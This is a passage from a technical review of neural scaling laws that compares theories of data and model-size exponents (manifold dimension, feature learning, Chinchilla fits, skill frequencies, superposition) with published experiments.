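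The square root applies only to tasks that wide networks learn this quickly. If the infinite-width error fell more slowly, as D^(−1/2), then by the same calculation the variance-limited regime would not begin until D ≈ w², which for a deep network is on the order of its parameter count.

Feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation during training, also delays the effects of finite width. Atanasov and colleagues controlled the amount of feature learning through the scale of the network's output. A small output scale forces the weights to move further, and the kernel then aligns with the target function. Networks that start from different random weights make more similar predictions, so the variance is lower and finite width matters only at larger sample sizes. The benefit of feature learning also appeared in wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR.

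The physicists Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully treated data and model size together in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. Their power-law data have M hidden components, and a linear model with N random features learns from D examples. With suitable regularisation, the loss is approximately proportional to

(1/N + 1/D)^α − 1/M^α.

When one of N and D is much smaller than the other, the loss depends only on the smaller one. Increasing only one eventually brings the loss to a plateau, so the best policy is to increase both in proportion. The power law ends when N and D reach M, because the model has then learned every component. Without noise, the loss then drops abruptly to zero, but with noisy labels it keeps falling as 1/D once N and D both exceed M. Sharma and Kaplan instead proposed that the noise floor stops the improvement.

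Maloney, Roberts and Sully define intrinsic dimension by how fast the average distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the number of points D grows. If the distance falls as D^(−1/d), the dimension is d. By this definition, data with 3,000 independent components can have a small d, because most of the variation lies in the first few. In their simulations, the distance fell roughly as D^(−α/12), which gives d ≈ 12/α instead of 4/α, so d can be inversely proportional to α with a constant other than 4.

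### When feature learning changes the exponent

If the kernel is fixed at the start of training, the exponent is fixed too. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) works out when a kernel that changes during training does better. Its model is a two-layer linear network whose features can adapt. The network trains on fresh data at every step, so the number of steps t also measures how much data it has seen.

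The result depends on an exponent β, which describes how easily the initial kernel can represent the target function. With fixed features, the loss falls as t^(−β). If β is above 1, the task is easy for the initial kernel, and feature learning can lower the loss but leaves the exponent unchanged. If β is below 1, the kernel keeps growing during training. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ). Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), so that t steps achieve as much as t^(2−χ) steps with the original kernel. The loss must therefore also fall as t^(−β(2−χ)), and equating the two exponents gives

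χ = β(2 − χ), so χ = 2β/(1 + β).

The exponent rises from 0.1 to 0.18 at β = 0.1 and from 0.5 to 0.67 at β = 0.5. It nearly doubles for the hardest tasks and does not change at β = 1.

Feature learning does not improve the exponent for model size in this model. This finding is weaker evidence because the model allows the network to recombine its N initial features but not to acquire new ones.

The predicted exponents matched those of four-layer ReLU networks learning functions on a circle and of networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, networks improved at the predicted rate at first and faster later. Bordelon and colleagues note that most real datasets appear to be hard in their sense. If so, the exponents that Bahri's team derived from fixed kernels are too low for most real tasks, even where the kernel's smoothness correctly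 reflects the dimension of the data.

Kernels may still describe finite networks well on some problems. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on three regression tasks, finite networks had data exponents similar to those at infinite width.

### A failed replication and an application to chemistry

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues tested the variance-limited regimes in *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025). They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, increasing either the width with a small dataset or the dataset size with a small network. Both exponents were about 0.5. They could not reproduce the earlier value of 1 and suggest that different learning rates and initialisations may be responsible.

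Nikolaou and colleagues also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and measured each network at its lowest test loss, whereas the 2021 width experiments used plain gradient descent for a set number of steps. Results depend, too, on how one estimates the plateau, since the predicted exponent applies only to the loss above it. The discrepancy counts against treating an exponent of 1 as universal in practice, but it doesn't refute the derivation for smooth training near a limit.

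The same study found that the effective rank of the neural tangent kernel, roughly the number of independent directions in which the network learns, rose with width and fell with dataset size. Similar exponents can therefore accompany opposite changes inside the network, so an exponent alone cannot identify the mechanism behind it. Feature learning began to fade at a width of about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. These thresholds may not carry over to large language models, which have much wider layers, because the study used plain feed-forward networks trained on little data.

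Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues used the theory to interpret their own chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2026, first released in October 2025). The models, called MIST, are transformers that learn to fill in missing parts of molecules written as text. To plan the largest one, the team trained 138 smaller models with up to 603 million parameters and fitted the loss as A/N^α + B/D^β + E, with corrections for poorly chosen training settings. The fit gave α = 0.93 for parameters (95% credible interval 0.77 to 1.09) and β = 0.54 for data (0.46 to 0.63).

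Wadell and colleagues conclude from α ≈ 1 that MIST is variance-limited in model size. This misapplies the 2021 result, which gives deep networks an exponent of 1 in width and therefore 1/2 in parameters at fixed depth. The interval for α excludes 1/2, and an α of 0.93 would correspond to an exponent of almost 1.9 in width at fixed depth.

The form of the fit raises a second problem. The term A/N^α is the reducible loss that remains when data are unlimited, which is the resolution-limited case. Variance-limited scaling in width would instead require a small, fixed dataset. A simpler interpretation is that both exponents are resolution-limited. Without the corrections for training settings, the fit was less accurate but gave exponents of 0.84 and 0.75, with widely overlapping intervals, as expected if duality held.

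For data, Wadell and colleagues apply the 4/d rule in reverse and infer that d is at least about 4/0.54, or 7.4. Sharma and Kaplan had warned that this use of the rule is circular, and it does not test the rule because Wadell and colleagues did not measure d. They also suggest that the molecules lie on a low-dimensional manifold, but the result does not show this, because 7.4 is only a lower bound unless the function the network has to learn is generic, which they did not check.

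## Language-model exponents and rival explanations, 2022 to 2026

In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan tried to match their rule to an exponent of 0.076 for language models. That number came from fitting the total loss with a power law that falls to zero. Such a fit leaves no room for irreducible loss, the part that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that includes this floor:

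L = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D).

Here E is the irreducible loss and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann's team used the results to design a model called Chinchilla, so the formula is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the formula Hoffmann's team had reported fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, so their optimiser stopped before it converged. They had also rounded too coarsely. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

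| Fit | α_N | α_D | Irreducible loss | 4/α_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.095 | not included | 53 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 11.8 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 11.5 |

The 2020 and 2024 values of α_N differ more than fourfold, but they may describe similar curves. With unlimited data, the revised formula gives a total loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at a billion. A straight line through these points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.080, though the formula's curve visibly bends over a wider range. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same effect in Pythia, a family of open language models, where leaving out the constant nearly halved the exponent.

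The higher exponent is the one to compare with the 4/d rule, because the rule describes how fast cross-entropy approaches the entropy of the text rather than zero. With that exponent, the dimension that would match the rule drops from about 53 to about 12, further below the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan measured in GPT-2. The inequality α ≥ 4/d still holds, but at d = 90 the observed exponent is almost eight times the minimum.

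The revised fit agrees with the manifold account in one respect. Its two exponents are equal within their standard errors of 0.02, as Bahri's team predicted for resolution-limited scaling. Equal exponents imply that model size and data should grow in proportion, which was Hoffmann's main practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that advice. The exponents' values are less certain. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately at each model size, α_D ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and it depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

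### A manifold theory for transformers

Sharma and Kaplan's derivation was heuristic and applied to ReLU networks. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved related results for transformers that learn a function f from D examples whose inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold. They construct a transformer that fits f patch by patch. Adding attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, makes it more accurate, while the number of transformer blocks depends only on log d.

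If f has smoothness r, with r at most 1, the squared error falls at least as fast as N^(−2r/d) with model size N. With dataset size D, it falls at least as fast as D^(−2r/(2r+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. As in Bickel and Li's rate, the extra term in the denominator comes from having only a finite sample.

Havrilla and Liao then set r = 1, so that f is Lipschitz but need not have a slope everywhere. This gives

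α_N = 2/d and α_D = 2/(2 + d).

Their exponent for model size is half of Sharma and Kaplan's because the 4/d rule assumes bounded second derivatives. With r = 2, the same formulas would give 4/d and 4/(4 + d), but the theorems don't cover that case.

To test the data exponent, they trained 125-million-parameter models on web pages (OpenWebText), database code (the SQL part of The Stack) and simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (TinyStories). Dataset sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15. The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of these, and most were too high. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and the largest exponent, as the theory predicts.

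This is better agreement than Sharma and Kaplan found for GPT-2, but it depends on two questionable choices. First, Havrilla and Liao fitted straight lines to the raw loss, as in 2020. Subtracting the irreducible loss would raise the observed exponents, probably well above the predictions. Second, they assumed r = 1, which they acknowledge is a simplification. At d = 15.6, their estimate for OpenWebText, the predicted α_D is 0.11 with r = 1 and 0.20 with r = 2. That difference is larger than the spread among the three datasets.

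The predictions for model size were less accurate. For GPT-2, Havrilla and Liao's numbers give a predicted exponent of 2/15.6, or 0.13, which is higher than the observed exponent they use, 0.076, although they describe the predictions as too low. The causes they suggest, undertrained large models and the entropy of text, would also make the observed exponent too small.

Their formulas imply that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), which can be checked without estimating d. Hoffmann's original α_N of 0.34 gives an α_D of 0.25, not far from the reported 0.28. The revised α_N gives 0.26, about five standard errors below the revised α_D of 0.37.

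### Why estimates of d for text disagree

Havrilla and Liao estimate d for text at roughly 13 to 20. For these values, the original 4/d rule gives exponents of 0.20 to 0.31, much closer to Chinchilla's 0.35 than the exponent it gives for d = 90. Whether the rule works for language therefore depends heavily on how one measures d.

Sharma and Kaplan got their high estimate by using the last token of each of 10,000 separate texts. Havrilla and Liao instead took 32 random tokens from each document, mixed them, and split them into batches of 4,096. A batch can therefore contain several tokens from the same passage, and Sharma and Kaplan had found a dimension of about 7 within a single passage. Mixing nearby and unrelated contexts should give a value between 7 and their high estimate.

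Havrilla and Liao also used a different estimator, a maximum-likelihood method with 20 neighbours per point, while Sharma and Kaplan's main method used two. More neighbours lowered the estimated dimension in Sharma and Kaplan's CIFAR-10 test, and smaller samples tend to lower it when the true dimension is high. All of these differences plausibly lowered Havrilla and Liao's estimate, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

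Havrilla and Liao checked what else affects the estimate of d and called it fairly stable. On The Pile, a large collection of mixed text, the estimate rose from 15.6 for a model with 410 million parameters to 20.0 for one with 12.8 billion. That is a modest change for a 31-fold increase in size, but the theory requires d to stay constant, and under the 4/d rule this rise would lower the exponent from 0.26 to 0.20.

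Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, again used the two-neighbour method to estimate d from the last token of each prompt. They found that d generally rose in the later stages of fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). It also changed with the number of worked examples in the prompt, although the model's weights stayed the same. They did not measure scaling exponents, but their results make it hard to assign a single d to a model, let alone to language.

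### Predicting the data exponent from text statistics

Cagnetta and colleagues derive α_D from two statistics of the text, which avoids the problem of measuring d. They propose that more data lets a model use words further back in the context.

The first statistic is how quickly correlations fade with distance. For each pair of token types, one can compare how often they occur n positions apart with how often they would do so by chance. The strongest correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, random fluctuations in these counts have a size of about D^(−1/2), so correlations are detectable only up to a distance n* at which

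n*^(−β) ≈ D^(−1/2), and so n* ≈ D^(1/(2β)).

The second statistic is how much a longer context helps. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, its remaining reducible loss is about n*^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

α_D = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so α_D = 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185 ± 0.013. Ten times as much data extends the usable context about 3.7-fold and cuts the reducible loss by about 35%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give α_D = 0.141 ± 0.025.

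Cagnetta and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers they trained from scratch. On WikiText, the 95% interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range at all eight points of the learning curve. On TinyStories, the two overlapped for fits to up to the first 10 of 12 points. The researchers expected the formula to fail for the largest datasets, where n* approaches the model's maximum context length.

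A more detailed test compared learning curves for predictions from different context lengths n. The theory implies that dividing D by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make these curves coincide. They did, and for most models the match worsened when β or γ moved outside its estimated range. One exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves coincided better with β between 0.6 and 0.7.

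Estimating γ requires trained models because direct counts become unreliable for long contexts, so the prediction is somewhat less independent of training than one based on a purely statistical measurement. However, γ was nearly the same for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers, for Mamba (a network without attention) and for a method based on counting word sequences, which supports treating it as a property of the text.

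The theory covers data but not model size, and the experiments reached usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens. Current models have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions of tokens. On WikiText, β changes at a distance of about 32 tokens, so an exponent measured at short range may not hold at longer range.

The claim that no earlier theory could predict such exponents is too strong if it means that nobody had tried, because Havrilla and Liao published predictions for models of similar scale in 2024. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only predictions made without adjustable assumptions, since Havrilla and Liao's result depends on choosing r = 1.

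The two groups also disagree about TinyStories. Havrilla and Liao observed an exponent of at most 0.15, while Cagnetta and colleagues predicted 0.185 and found it consistent with their own training runs. The training setups and fitting ranges differed, so both measurements could be sound. But a gap of at least 0.035 on the same dataset makes a match within 0.02 less impressive.

### Skills and word frequencies

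Other theories start from the uneven frequencies of things in text. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, learned in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the loss remaining after a model learns the first n skills is proportional to n^(−a), by the same sum as in Bahri's kernel calculation. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to N, then α_N = a. With D examples, a skill appears often enough to learn only if its frequency is above about 1/D, so n is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)) and α_D = a/(1 + a).

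Michaud and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on toy datasets. They also used language-model gradients to group predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies matched the observed scaling exponent. But they derive the same relation between α_N and α_D as Havrilla and Liao, so the revised Chinchilla fit counts against both theories.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) generalises this approach to patterns whose frequencies follow a Zipf law, k^(−z) with z above 1. It obtains α_D = (z − 1)/z and α_N = g(z − 1), where g, between 0 and 1, describes how efficiently an architecture uses its parameters. Setting z to 1.58 and g to 0.60 reproduces both revised Chinchilla exponents, but this does not test the theory, because it fits two numbers with two free parameters.

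The patterns cannot simply be words, because Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured Zipf exponents of about 0.94 for individual tokens in WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, below the range that Zou and colleagues assume. They analyse a model that predicts each token from the previous one through a representation of limited width, and its error closely followed their formulas on both datasets. For Zipf exponents below 1 and a large vocabulary, however, the theory implies that widening the model helps little until its width is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary.

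Zou and colleagues criticise manifold theories for overlooking the discrete, uneven nature of real data. The two explanations can coexist, though, because learning a skill may require approximating a function on a manifold. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines them in one model. When the data form separate clusters, the loss follows the smaller of two exponents, one set by skill frequencies and the other proportional to 1/d. A manifold would then limit language models only if its dimension d were high enough to make the second exponent the smaller one.

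### Exponents that do not depend on the data

Theories in which the data barely affect the exponent conflict more directly with Kaplan's explanations. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) start from the fact that a language model of width w represents far more than w features. It does this by superposition, which gives features directions that overlap slightly. When many directions share a w-dimensional space as evenly as possible, their average squared overlap is about 1/w. If interference from this overlap dominates the loss, the loss also falls as 1/w.

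In their toy model, strong superposition produced an exponent close to 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies. With weak superposition, the exponent depended on those frequencies, much as in the skills account. In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, overlaps roughly followed 1/w and the fitted loss exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, whose parameter count grew as w^2.52, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

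Bahri's team had also derived a 1/w law, but for wide networks with a small, fixed dataset. The superposition law applies when data are plentiful and the model is too narrow. In that case, the manifold account instead predicts an exponent that depends on d. Liu and colleagues suggested that width limits representation, while manifold fitting might govern the loss due to limited depth.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, no longer give the manifold that role. They argue that layers average out one another's errors, so the depth-related loss falls as 1/depth. If depth grows in proportion to width w, N grows as w³ and α_N is 1/3. They derive the same exponent for data from the softmax function, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities and slows learning when one outcome is much more likely than the rest.

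Both revised Chinchilla exponents are within two standard errors of 1/3. Fits to four Pythia models that left the training-time exponent free gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker, because Liu and Gore mostly fixed those exponents in advance and checked whether the curves fitted.

If they are right, the data manifold could affect the coefficients of the scaling law for well-trained language models but not its exponents, and the 4/d rule would not apply. They suggest that Cagnetta's lower, data-dependent exponents describe early training, before predictions become sharply peaked. This explanation would reconcile the two sets of measurements, but it still needs to be tested by following the same models from one phase to the other on several datasets.

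Barkeshli and colleagues provide evidence against a different assumption, that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph of 8,192 nodes, each connected at random to about 13 others. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and these fitted much better than exponential curves.

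They then made the data more like language. With irreducible loss included, α_N fell from 0.98 for text generated from word-pair frequencies to 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer, and to about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer transformer and real text. That α_N varies with the data is a problem for universal exponents, although Liu and Gore could reply that their theory requires more predictable text and larger models. The data alone did not determine α_N, which was only 0.35 for real text under a different training setup.

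Barkeshli and colleagues consider the manifold explanation inapplicable because sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. That argument is incomplete, since Sharma and Kaplan place the manifold in the network's representation rather than its input. The random walks are still a difficult case for Sharma and Kaplan's theory, because the next step depends only on the current node. The network therefore has to learn a table for 8,192 separate points, with no smooth function between them to approximate more closely. A power law in the loss doesn't by itself show that a network is fitting a manifold, though language models may still do so.
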